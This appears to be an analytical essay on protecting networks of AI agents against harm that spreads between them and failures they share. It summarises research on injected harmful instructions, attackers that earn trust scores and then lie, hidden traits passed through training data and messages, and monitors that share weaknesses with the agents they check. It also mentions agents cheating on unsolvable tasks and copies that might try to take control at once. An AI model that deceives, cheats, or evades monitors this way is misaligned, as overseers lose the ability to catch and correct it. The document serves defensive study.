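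Cutting the links between clusters that still share a resource, such as a server, can leave them able to harm each other but unable to agree on how to avoid it. In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents could agree on rules might have prevented this.

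Better performance does not always improve safety. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Safety tests of individual agents would miss these group abilities, which could appear suddenly if the agents' tasks were assigned in a better way.

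This is a hypothesis about future systems, and the paper does not test it. But the agents in the July 2026 incident together reached milestones that single agents probably would not have reached. If an ability is dangerous, losing it and working more slowly are both benefits of isolation. For routine tasks such as checking invoices, the lost performance brings no such benefit.

### Opening a boundary part of the way

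Most of these drawbacks come from sealing clusters completely, which a company doesn't have to do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats the openness of a boundary as something designers can adjust. The paper is about markets in which AI agents trade with each other, and it calls such a market permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the outside economy and vice versa. It argues that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, but that partial separation could stop a crash among agents from spreading. Among other things, it suggests giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money.

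A separate currency would limit financial losses, but it wouldn't stop a hostile instruction in a message. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that no single participant controls how open a market is. A company can set the boundaries between its own clusters but not those of its suppliers, and a supplier that deals with two of the company's clusters may connect them.

Within a company, even an imperfect filter can make a large difference. In the earlier example of leaky clusters, an affected cluster of 100 spread harmful behaviour to an average of 3.2 others. A filter that stops 80 percent of harmful messages would reduce that to 0.64, so outbreaks would die out, and most ordinary messages would still get through.

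Such a filter also blocks harmless messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly stops 5 percent of the others, it blocks about 62 harmless messages for every harmful one it catches. Some of these may be warnings, because a warning that quotes a hostile instruction looks much like the instruction. The filter also leaves the clusters exposed to any harm it does not recognise. An attacker who finds a wording that gets through once can probably use it at every boundary with the same filter, so a company might choose a monitor from another model family.

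### The cost of suspicious agents

Another option is to leave the links open and make the agents more careful. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how much this reduces cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction that would cause an explosion if the agents followed it. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five older OpenAI models.

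Two of the defences were general safety instructions. The passive version told agents to watch for attempts to manipulate them, and the active version also told them to alert their colleagues. The other two defences, called vaccines, gave agents a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. In the passive vaccine the agent had only refused the request, and in the active vaccine it had also warned the others.

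To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents instructions that were unusual but harmless and counted how often they followed them. The averages across the five models were:

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
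| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

The safety instructions caused almost all of the "tax" in the title, the loss of cooperation. With active instructions, one version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but followed only 17 percent of the harmless requests, down from 92 percent. The vaccines did not reduce cooperation on average, but their protection varied between models. With the passive vaccine, the share of simulations without an explosion rose from 81 to 100 percent for one GPT-4o version but stayed at 50 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Safety instructions made the oldest model, GPT-3.5, less safe.

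Even the worst of these defences allowed more cooperation than a sealed boundary, which blocks every request from outside. But one simulation in ten still ended in an explosion under the best defence. Peigné and colleagues used only 12 hostile prompts and fairly simple attacks, and they measured cooperation by whether agents followed odd requests, which is an imperfect test. These defences may also do little against a wrong figure, like the warning in the *Mind Viruses* experiments. The active defences work partly by having agents warn each other, and in sealed clusters such warnings would stop at the boundary.

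### Trust that an attacker can earn

Agents could also give more weight to colleagues that have proved reliable. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this with a model from sociology in which each agent's opinion is a mixture of its starting belief, its current view and the views of its neighbours. In a fully connected group of N agents, one attacker that never changes its mind determines this share of the group's average final opinion:

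1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N × [1 − ψ(1 − w)])

Here w is the share of attention that the other agents give the attacker, and ψ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far they follow their peers instead of their own starting beliefs.

Suppose ψ is 0.8. If agents give all their colleagues equal attention, the attacker's share is 38 percent in a group of ten and only 0.5 percent in a group of 1,000, which supports large networks. But if the attacker is persuasive enough to get 20 percent of everyone's attention, its share in the group of 1,000 is 44 percent, so the group's size hardly protects it. If agents have no attachment to their starting beliefs, a single stubborn attacker eventually wins over every agent it is connected to, directly or through others, and only a sealed boundary would limit its influence.

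In experiments with four to eight agents, larger groups generally resisted one attacker better, as the formula predicts. Making agents more stubborn also tended to help, but Abedini and colleagues point out that stubborn agents find it harder to agree when they should.

They then tested trust scores. A central manager gave each agent ten questions with known answers and based its score on how many it got right. The other agents saw the score next to each of its messages, with instructions to follow the most trusted colleagues over a simple majority. The table shows how often an attacker turned an ordinary agent's right answer into a wrong one:

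| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker earns trust first | Scores updated later, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores worked well unless the attacker answered the test questions correctly and started lying afterwards. It then did far more damage than it could have without scores, because the other agents had instructions to trust it. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions prevented much of this damage, but for three of the five models the attacker still did better than with no scores.

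Trust scores therefore protect best against agents that are unreliable from the start. They also require questions with known answers, which a company won't have for most real decisions. Abedini and colleagues note that an attacker might lie only about particular decisions the test questions don't cover. Its score would then stay high however often the manager updated it.

### Quarantine between clusters

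A company can also hold new agents or outside files in a separate cluster and watch them before letting them into the others. Hess tested the equivalent for animals, a quarantine population, and found that it reduced the risk of extinction most when it was at the centre of a chain of patches or of a layout with arms spreading from the middle. A single quarantine patch was of little use when animals could move directly between any two patches, presumably because most of them never passed through it.

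A quarantine cluster for AI agents would likewise need to be on the only route between the clusters it protects. That would make it a hub, and an attacker who took it over could reach all of them. The quarantine would also miss any harm that stays inactive during the observation period, much as the fixed trust scores missed an attacker that behaved well at first.

Quarantine delays helpful messages as well as harmful ones. If the number of affected agents doubles every hour, it will have grown 64-fold by the time a warning held for six hours arrives. Short alerts in a fixed format, such as the name of a file to stop using, could skip quarantine because they leave almost no room for hidden instructions. An attacker could still send false alerts, and clusters that obeyed every alert would stop using any file the attacker named.

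## Failures that strike identical agents at the same time

Suppose 100 clusters of agents run on the same model, and each pays the invoices of a different firm. The clusters are isolated, with no shared tools, files or memory. One morning a large supplier sends all 100 firms an invoice in a new layout. The model misreads the account number, and by noon every cluster has paid the wrong account.

Isolation does not help here, because no agent influenced another. The example contradicts the fourth premise of the case for isolation, that separate clusters do not fail together for a shared reason. One way to tell such a failure from contagion is to ask whether a cluster would still have failed if the others had never existed, as it would have in the invoice example.

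Engineers call this common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". In a lecture, Zio (2025) gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example and contrasts it with the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, a cascade in which each failure put more load on the components still working. Harm that spreads from agent to agent is more like the blackout.

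Agents built on the same or closely related models form a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. Reid and colleagues (2025) call the equivalent failure in groups of agents "monoculture collapse".

Besides a model, agents may share standing instructions, tools, software updates and sources of information, and any of these could cause them to fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, similarly groups components as likely to fail together if they are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. If 100 clusters ran on 100 different models but all used the same wrong exchange rate, they could still all fail on the same day.

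### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate the chance that components fail together from a shared cause. In this model, a fraction β of a component's failure probability q comes from causes that hit every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that hit one component at a time. The chance of a common-cause failure is therefore β × q.

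If each of 100 clusters has a 0.01 probability of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If a tenth of each cluster's failure probability comes from a common cause that makes every cluster fail, the chance is about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

| Share of failure probability from a common cause (β) | Chance that at least one cluster fails | Expected number of failed clusters | Chance that all 100 fail |
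|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 63% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 in 100 |

As β rises, failures become rarer but larger. Average losses hardly change, so a company that tracks only those would not notice the difference. In the bottom row, the 100 sealed clusters have the same risks as the single network in the opening example, which had a 1 percent chance of losing every agent.

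At best, isolation reduces the chance of total failure from q to about β × q. With β = 0.1, that is a tenfold reduction, which leaves the chance far above the "practically zero" of the opening example. Adding clusters doesn't help, since 1,000 sealed clusters would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing together.

In engineered systems with redundant parts, common causes typically account for about a tenth of failures. Nobody has measured this fraction, β, for clusters of AI agents, and it probably varies widely with the kind of failure. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause hits every cluster or none, when many real causes hit only some.

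### Spare copies and separate designs

Computer security researchers had this argument long before there were AI agents. In 2003 Microsoft's Windows dominated personal computing, with 94 percent of US sales of such consumer software the year before. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that nearly all computers therefore had the same weaknesses, so a malicious program that worked on one would work on most of the others. (Their publisher, a trade association, had long opposed Microsoft's dominance.)

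They distinguished spare copies of a system from different kinds of system. Spare copies protect well against random faults, but more computers with the same weakness "cannot help if an attack can reach them all". By this reasoning, a backup cluster running the same model protects a company from a broken server but not from an input that causes the model to make errors.

The main examples in *CyberInsecurity* were worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They needed both a shared weakness and links between computers, so sealed clusters would have stopped them. But an attacker who can reach each cluster separately, say by emailing all of them, can exploit a shared weakness without any links between clusters.

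Different designs, the obvious remedy, can still have the same faults. N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, has several teams write the same program separately and combines the programs' outputs by vote. Calculations in its favour usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

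In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals showed a missile worth intercepting. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million new cases. Six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time.

But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Programs from different universities also shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them, although less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

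The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI models, the failures that remain after safety testing would be those that models are most likely to share.

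The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, so the question has become practical again.

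### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models share mistakes too, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

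Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were more likely to agree, but not by much. In the larger set, two models of average accuracy that shared neither would give the same wrong answer about 40 percent of the time when both were wrong. Sharing both added about 14 percentage points. Most of the agreement beyond chance therefore occurs even between unrelated models, so a buyer cannot remove it by using several suppliers.

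Models with different labels are occasionally almost identical. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. This does not necessarily make them more dangerous, because they make fewer errors. In the beta-factor model, if q falls tenfold while β rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of total failure drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

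Kim and colleagues' measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not β. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring total failure. All 37 models tested got the same 160 of about 12,000 questions wrong. Even if each model had been wrong 80 percent of the time, all 37 would have missed only about three of the same questions had their errors been independent. Some of the 160 may be very hard or have a wrong official answer.

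Kim and colleagues also simulated a setup much like a set of sealed clusters. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. With the language models, about 20 percent got none, even though no firm knew what the others had decided. The difference overstates the shared error, because some applicants really were less suitable and even perfect models would all have ranked them low.

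A company that wants a mix of models therefore needs to know which ones actually fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from how models write. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two replies had in common by compressing them. If C(x) is the size of reply x after compression, and C(xy) the size of the two replies compressed together, the distance between them is

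(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two replies compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. The distance between them is 0.33 if they compress to 140 bytes together, which means they have a lot in common, and 1 if they take 220 bytes, which means they have nothing in common. Tieman and Markou then subtracted the distance expected from the replies' length and mix of characters, which left a measure of how each model orders its text.

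Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten of the unrelated tests that Tieman and Markou tried. The relationship was weak. After they controlled for accuracy and differences in meaning, the correlation averaged −0.22, and it was about half as strong when they used the most demanding of three ways to measure meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they controlled for how the models write.

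Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models that would answer by majority vote. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Choosing for diversity thus removed only about one error in ten. Tieman and Markou suspect that there is little diversity to exploit, even though their models came from 20 providers. They argue that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. They did not test such counts directly, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest the same. Neither study tested agents that use tools or work over many steps.

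### Losing diversity alone and in company

Agents can also become alike after they start work. If that happens only because they talk to each other, isolation would keep them different, which would support the fourth premise. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of communication from other causes by running the same agents both in groups and alone in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*.

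Each run had 25 copies of one small open model. The researchers gave them different jobs and opinions, balanced between the two sides of a political question such as whether to raise immigration. For ten rounds, each agent wrote a short argument after reading its own previous argument and, in the groups, its contacts' previous arguments. A separate model scored each argument from strongly against to strongly for. The researchers measured diversity as the variance of these scores, which is zero when all the agents agree.

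| Arrangement | Average loss of diversity after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 44% |
| Ring with a few shortcuts, about 6 contacts each | 70% |
| Two blocks with few links between them, about 7 contacts each | 82% |
| Fully connected | 86% |

Agents working alone kept 56 percent of their diversity, four times as much as fully connected agents, but they still lost 44 percent. Nearly all of that loss came between the first and second rounds. Part of it may be due to the experiment's design, because the instruction to match the strength of their wording to their opinion appeared only in the first round.

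The two-block arrangement most resembles two clusters with some links between them, and it did hardly better than full connection. About four in five links were inside a block, yet the two blocks almost never ended up with clearly different opinions. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side. Groups also ended with more extreme opinions than the same agents had alone, so they were not simply compromising.

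The agents were small models discussing questions with no right answer, and about half had instructions to favour information that supported their existing beliefs. The experiment shows that agents lose their independence, but it doesn't show that they fail a task together. Groups lost most of that independence by the second round, so Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgment before it reads the others'. This could be a simple precaution for companies that use several agents to check each other.

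### When many copies turn at once

The same reasoning applies to agents that misbehave on purpose, not only to mistakes like a wrong payment. Anderson is more concerned with agents that behave well in most situations and badly in a few than with the agent in many accounts of dangerous AI, which pursues a hidden goal everywhere. If one copy misbehaves in a certain situation, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same. The unsolved tasks in the July 2026 incident, for instance, put many agents in a situation where cheating looked like the only way to succeed.

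Anderson therefore expects "sudden turns" by large groups. A single passage in an AI company's main code repository could set off every agent that reads it. In the worst case he imagines, every agent working in that repository tries to take control at the same moment, without needing a plan or a signal.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming harmful on any given day. If the agents fail independently, staff have to deal with about one a day. If they all fail together, staff have to deal with 10,000 at once, on average once every 27 years. The daily average is the same in both cases, but the company could learn very little about the risk of simultaneous failure from years of good behaviour.

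Developers sometimes argue that their models are safe by citing evidence that current models have no consistent goals across situations. Anderson says this argument would not hold for identical agents, because many copies can fail at once if they react badly to a single situation they share. He considers such failures less dangerous than deliberate coordination between agents, but thinks AI companies underestimate them.

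We can still only guess how strongly failures would be correlated across copies of an agent. Anderson acknowledges that such failures have many possible explanations, which imply different amounts of correlation. The July incident cannot settle the question, because the agents were also influencing each other.

He argues that a monitor, the model that checks what agents do, should always be a different model from the agents it watches, which is already usual, and ideally one from a different family, which is rarer. Otherwise a passage that makes the agents misbehave might also affect the monitor. Suppose such a passage appears once a year. If the monitor has a 90 percent chance of being affected too, the company can expect an undetected mass failure about every 13 months. If a monitor from another family has a 20 percent chance, the company can expect one every five years.

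Those percentages are invented, but Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when one model graded another's answers. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it especially overrated models from its own company. Models from different companies also share many errors, so a monitor from another family is better than a copy but not an independent check.

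### The case for using one model everywhere

Diversity has drawbacks, and some people prefer monoculture. Geer wrote in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, a 2005 follow-up to the Microsoft report, that a company can avoid monoculture to survive, or embrace it to get "strongly consistent risk management exactly because everything is all alike". Geer still favoured avoiding it, but embracing it has real advantages.

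Testing is more likely to catch a given flaw when all the agents run the same model. Suppose a company can do 10,000 test runs, and every model has one serious flaw that appears in 1 run out of 2,000. If the company uses a single model, the tests have a 0.7 percent chance of missing its flaw. If it divides the runs evenly among ten models with different flaws, the chance of missing each flaw rises to 61 percent, so about six of the ten go undetected on average.

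With 100 clusters, an average of less than one has an undiscovered flaw under the single model, compared with about 61 under the mix. The chance that every cluster has one is 0.7 percent either way, but the flaws in the mix have different triggers, so one bad input could not activate them all. If the ten models shared the flaw, as the evidence on correlated errors suggests they sometimes would, the mix would lose some of that advantage, though the company would also learn about the other models from any test that found the flaw in one.

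A single model also lets a company choose the most accurate one, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms would choose the algorithm but would hire better people overall if both used their own rankings.

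The reason is that when two firms use the same ranking, whichever hires second gets the next name on the list. With its own ranking, it would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. If two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is better on average than the second choice on either. This result depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it would not apply to clusters that pay separate firms' invoices, but it might apply to clusters that bid for the same contracts.

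Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the analogy with farming is not enough to condemn shared algorithms. They point out that everyone could use a single "ensemble" that combines all the different algorithms, and that it would do at least as well as the original mix, and often better.

Whether it is safer for every cluster to use the same majority vote of several models, or for different clusters to use different models, depends on what a company wants to avoid. Suppose three models each fail on 10 percent of inputs, independently of each other. If every cluster uses a majority vote of all three, the clusters fail on 2.8 percent of inputs, always together. If a third of the clusters use each model, an average of 10 percent of clusters fail on a given input, but all of them fail together on only 0.1 percent of inputs. The shared vote cuts the average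 failure rate from 10 to 2.8 percent but makes it 28 times as likely that every cluster fails at once.

A single model is also easier to repair. Once a company understands a flaw, it can send one correction to all 100 clusters, whereas ten models may need ten corrections. But a bad update sent to all the clusters would break them on the same day. A company can limit this risk by updating a few clusters first and watching for problems before updating the rest.

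It can quarantine unfamiliar inputs in the same way. If one cluster had processed the supplier's new invoice a day before the rest, and someone had noticed the error in time, the loss could have been one payment instead of 100, even with identical agents.

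## How a mix of different models changes the spread

A company can run its agents on several models, which makes it less likely that they all fail at once. A mix can also slow the spread of harm from agent to agent. An instruction worded to fool one model may have no effect on another, in which case agents running on the second model won't pass it on.

How much mixing different models helps depends on transfer, t, which is how well a harmful element made for one model works on another. At t = 0 it does not work on other models, and at t = 1 it works on them as well as on the model it was made for.

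### The arithmetic of transfer

Take a network with k types of model, all equally common, and a harmful element made for one of them. If every agent ran on that type, each affected agent would affect R others. In the mix, only one contact in k runs on it, and the element's chance of affecting any other contact is smaller by the factor t. Each affected agent therefore affects an average of

R × (1 + (k − 1) × t) / k

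others. With R = 3 and four types, this comes to 0.75 if nothing transfers, and the outbreak dies out. If t is 0.5, it comes to about 1.9, and the outbreak grows. The dividing line is t = 0.11, so the mix stops this outbreak only if the element is less than about a ninth as effective on the other models.

| Transfer | 2 types | 4 types | 10 types | Lowest possible with any number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
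| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.5 |

The last column is R × t. If t is above 1/R, which is a third in this example, no number of models will stop the outbreak, but a mix still makes it smaller. With four types and t = 0.5, a large outbreak would reach about 71 percent of agents, compared with 94 percent if they all ran on the targeted model.

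The types also have to be about equally common. If 70 percent of agents run on the targeted model and nothing transfers to the rest, the reproduction number is still 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. A company with ten suppliers gets little protection if one of them provides most of its agents.

An attacker can also adapt to the mix by using an instruction that works on every model, even if it works only half as well as one tailored to a single model. If the tailored instruction has a reproduction number of 3 among identical agents, the general one has 1.5 and spreads more slowly. Among four types of model with no transfer between them, the tailored instruction drops to 0.75 and dies out, while the general one stays at 1.5 and keeps spreading. Mixing models therefore protects best against harm that nobody has designed or selected to work on many models.

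### More ways in, but less room to spread

Suppose each type of model has a 5 percent chance of being vulnerable to some harmful element in circulation. In a network with one type, the chance that the element can get in is 5 percent. In a network with four types whose weaknesses are independent, it can get in if at least one type is vulnerable, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. But the chance that all four are vulnerable is only 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

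The size of an outbreak depends on how many types are open. If R is 3 and only one of the four types is open, the reproduction number is 0.75, and an outbreak affects four agents on average. A large outbreak is possible only if at least two types are open.

| | One type of model | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the element can get in | 5% | 18.5% |
| Chance that a large outbreak is possible | 5% | 1.4% |
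| Share of all agents affected in a large outbreak | 94% | usually 29% |

Mixing models makes it more likely that at least one agent is infected, but much less likely that nearly all of them are. A company that can't tolerate even one affected agent is therefore better off with one model, while a company that mainly fears losing nearly all its agents is better off with four.

Real models share many weaknesses, even when they come from different companies, so the true figures for a mix probably lie between the two columns.

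### Mixing inside clusters or between them

A company with several models and many clusters can either include every model in each cluster or run each cluster on a single model and vary the model between clusters. The two designs use the same agents but fail in different ways.

For simple contagion with little transfer, mixing inside clusters works better. In the earlier example of leaky clusters, an affected cluster of 100 identical agents seeded an average of 3.2 others. If the company runs each cluster on one of four models and nothing transfers between models, three in four leaks reach a cluster that the element can't affect. Each affected cluster then seeds an average of 0.8 others, and the outbreak dies out.

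If every cluster contains all four models instead, each affected agent affects about 0.5 colleagues rather than 2, because the element meets a different model at most steps and not only when it crosses between clusters. The average outbreak inside a cluster shrinks from 64 agents to about two, and each affected cluster spreads the element to about 0.025 others.

The comparison is less one-sided when a model fails everywhere at once, for example because a shared trigger reaches all its copies. Suppose there are five models and 100 sealed clusters of ten agents each. A mixed cluster has two agents on each model, while uniform clusters use one model each, with 20 clusters per model. This example assumes that a cluster works as long as most of its agents do.

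| Models that fail | Mixed clusters lost | Uniform clusters lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| 3 of 5 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| 4 of 5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

If each model has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the company loses an average of 0.12 clusters out of 100 with mixed clusters and 5 with uniform ones. The chance of losing at least one cluster is about 0.12 percent with mixed clusters and 23 percent with uniform ones. But mixed clusters all fail together, so the chance of losing all 100 is also about 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 860, compared with about 1 in 3 million for uniform clusters.

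These results depend heavily on the assumption that a cluster keeps working as long as most of its agents do. If a cluster instead fails once 30 percent of its agents are bad, as in an earlier example, two failed models bring down every mixed cluster, and the chance of losing all 100 rises to 2.3 percent. If one bad agent can do the damage, for example because every agent can delete the cluster's files, a single failed model harms all 100 mixed clusters but only 20 uniform ones. Mixing models inside clusters is therefore the better choice for work that agents check or vote on, but a poor choice where each agent can do serious harm alone.

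### Evidence from rice fields

Farmers have tested mixing on a far larger scale than AI researchers have. Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, worked with farmers across thousands of hectares in Yunnan, China, where a fungal disease called rice blast damaged the local sticky rice. The farmers planted rows of sticky rice between rows of hybrid rice that resisted the disease better. Blast on the sticky rice was 94 percent less severe than where it grew alone, and the sticky rice yielded 89 percent more. By the end of the two-year programme, the farmers had stopped spraying against the disease.

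Neighbouring plants in the trial were of different types, which is equivalent to mixing models inside a cluster. The trial supports the idea that resistant neighbours can protect vulnerable individuals, but it doesn't show that every mix provides this protection. The farmers knew which variety was resistant, whereas a company usually doesn't know which of its models, if any, will resist the next attack.

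Part of the benefit may also have come from the sticky rice's height rather than from resistance. It stood taller than the hybrid rice around it, which probably kept it drier and less hospitable to the fungus. A fungus also needs time to evolve a way around a resistant variety, whereas an attacker can rewrite an instruction in minutes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best argument for mixing AI models comes from an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic test. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They train another model, the student, on those lists, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

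Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. But the effect almost disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This is probably because copies of a model begin with the same internal connections between concepts, so training a student to imitate its teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other traits. A student with different connections would learn only the numbers.

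Transfer looked close to zero for this effect, so a company could keep such traits out of later models by never training a model on the output of its own copies. This would be especially useful because the harm is hard to trace. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even someone who traced a behaviour to the right data might not see how the two were related.

Later work has weakened this reassurance. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is still most consistent between models derived from the same one, but traits can also pass between models with different origins if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. The evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* (2026), in which Draganov, Dur and colleagues had a teacher model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion answer general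 questions. They removed the answers that revealed this liking and trained other models on the rest.

Nearly all their combinations of teacher, student and target worked, though to very different degrees. In one set of tests, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 and the students were three other models. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Student | Target: Ronald Reagan | Target: Catholicism |
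|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

The same students never favoured these targets after training on clean data. Gemma 4 is the teacher's closest relative, yet it was the least affected in the Reagan test. Qwen3 was the most affected in one column and the least in the other. The amount of transfer between two models therefore depends on what is being transferred.

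These percentages are only a rough guide to t, which compares each student with a copy of the teacher. If we use them as t, with R = 3 and four equally common models, a transfer of 6 percent gives a reproduction number of about 0.9, and a transfer of 96 percent gives about 2.9. The same mix could therefore stop one hidden preference from spreading but barely slow another.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* raises a different doubt about the original effect by attributing it to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of the whole model. If that is right, Cloud and colleagues' finding may matter less for models that companies train in other ways.

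### The same route between working agents

Hidden traits can also pass through ordinary messages, without any training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six copies of Qwen2.5 7B in a chain, with each agent writing to the next. They told the first agent to favour a three-digit number, chosen because it made this model more likely to name a certain animal. For lions, one such number was 613. They excluded the conversations that mentioned the animal, fewer than 1 percent, and asked every agent for its favourite animal.

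Merely discussing a number could change the answers, so Weckbecker and colleagues compared the chosen numbers with random ones. The table shows how many times more often agents named a lion after conversations about the chosen numbers:

| Position in the chain | Average of ten chosen numbers | Most effective number |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.2 | 65.6 |
| Second | 6.3 | 24.7 |
| Third | 5.0 | 23.9 |
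| Fourth | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The bias weakened along the chain, but for three of the ten animals tested, the difference from random numbers was still statistically significant at the sixth agent. Distance would not weaken the bias in a small, fully connected cluster, because every other agent is one step from the source.

The effect on truthfulness, a more serious matter than animals, was slight. In a chain of three agents, accuracy on a truthfulness test differed between numbers linked to truthful answers and numbers linked to common misconceptions by an average of 1 percentage point at the first agent and 0.4 at the third. Discussing numbers of either kind lowered accuracy by more than that, from 78.7 percent to between about 70 and 75 percent. Telling an agent to give misleading answers was a much stronger attack, lowering accuracy to 63.4 percent.

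Weckbecker and colleagues expect the link between a number and an animal to be specific to each model, but they did not test a mixed group. They point out that several models might come to favour the same number while only one connects it with the animal. The formula for mixed populations doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that an unaffected agent doesn't pass the harm on.

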